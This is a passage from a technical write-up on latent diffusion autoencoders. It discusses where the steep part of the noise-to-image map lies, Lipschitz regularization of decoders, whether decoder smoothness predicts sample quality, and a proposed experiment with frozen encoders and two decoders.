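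Latent diffusion models can have a smooth decoder despite this limit, because the limit applies to the whole path from noise to image. The decoder can be perfectly smooth if the codes have a hole between the groups, as in the top row of the one-pixel table, and the diffusion model moves every sample to one side of it. The steep part of the map is then in the denoising steps. If the codes have no hole, the steep part must be in the decoder. A latent space without holes and a smooth decoder are therefore competing goals whenever the data come in separate groups.

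Penalising steepness only at chosen codes can also move the steep part elsewhere. In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) trained a network to draw a cat when its code was 0 and a circle when it was 1, and penalised change at codes of 1/3 and 2/3. The network became flat at those two points, and almost all the change happened between 0 and 1/3. Adding noise around real codes has the same weakness, since it smooths the decoder only where the noise reaches. Liu and colleagues instead penalise an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which acts everywhere. The size of the bound is learned during training, because a bound fixed in advance can be too small for the network to fit the shapes.

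### Which smoothness predicts sample quality?

The best candidate for a smoothness measure that predicts sample quality is the decoder's tolerance of random errors about as large as the generator's, relative to the spread of the codes. More tolerance helps only up to a point, it predicts some scores but not others, and the image results suggest that the layout of the codes matters at least as much. I expect tolerance to identify bad autoencoders more reliably than it ranks good ones. There is no comparable evidence for the encoder's sensitivity to small input perturbations, which adversarial training targets, because none of these studies measures it.

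No study here isolates the effect of decoder smoothness either, because each one changes the codes along with the decoder, and so changes what the diffusion model has to learn. A simple experiment would use one frozen encoder, one diffusion model trained on its codes, and two decoders, one trained on clean codes and the other on noisy ones. Decoding the same generated codes with both would show how much the decoder's smoothness affects sample quality.

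The closest result comes from a variant of RoAR-VAE in which the final decoder shared its weights with the extra decoder, so it also learned to reconstruct images from corrupted codes. Its average score was 62.13, against 63.86 with separate decoders. The extra training on corrupted codes did not come with better samples, although sharing the weights could also have changed the codes, and it gave one network two conflicting tasks.
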